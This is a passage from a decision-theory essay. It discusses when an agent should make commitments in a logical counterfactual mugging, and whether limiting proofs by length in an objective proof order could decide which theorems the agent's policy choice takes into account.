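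One possible remedy is a prior under which almost every commitment looks bad until the agent has learned a great deal, but nobody has constructed one. The post instead proposes an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and makes commitments using everything it currently knows. This agent does well in problems like Newcomb's if it anticipates them. It might have to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should commit to anything, so its early errors may matter less.

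But this agent could also start rewriting itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. If it first hears of the mugging after learning that the digit is even, it refuses to pay. In effect, it decides from the stage at which it first thinks of making a commitment, which depends on what it happens to consider first.

### Whether an objective order would remove the choice

If mathematicians found an objective proof order that tracked dependence correctly, a designer could use it to work out which facts vary with the agent's decision, but not how much mathematics the agent's probabilities should already take into account. In the mugging, the $10,000 would depend on the agent's policy and the digit would not. An agent that knew the digit was even could get both of these right and still conclude that paying loses $100, because it has ruled out the case where it could receive the $10,000.

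The order could still provide a common set of stages. A designer might let an agent choose its policy using every theorem that has a PA proof of at most 1,000 lines. Two agents that followed this rule would start from the same theorems, whatever each had learned first, so they would be less likely to choose policies that work badly together. But somebody would have to choose PA, the way of measuring proofs, and the limit of 1,000 lines.

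Sometimes no limit on proof length would work. Suppose the shortest proof that the digit is even takes 500 lines, and the shortest proof that the predictor's test tracks the agent's policy takes 2,000. Any limit that lets the agent prove the theorem about the predictor, which gives it a reason to pay, also lets it prove that the digit is even. The designer would instead have to choose individual theorems according to what the predictor holds fixed when it tests the agent, and a proof's length does not show what that is.
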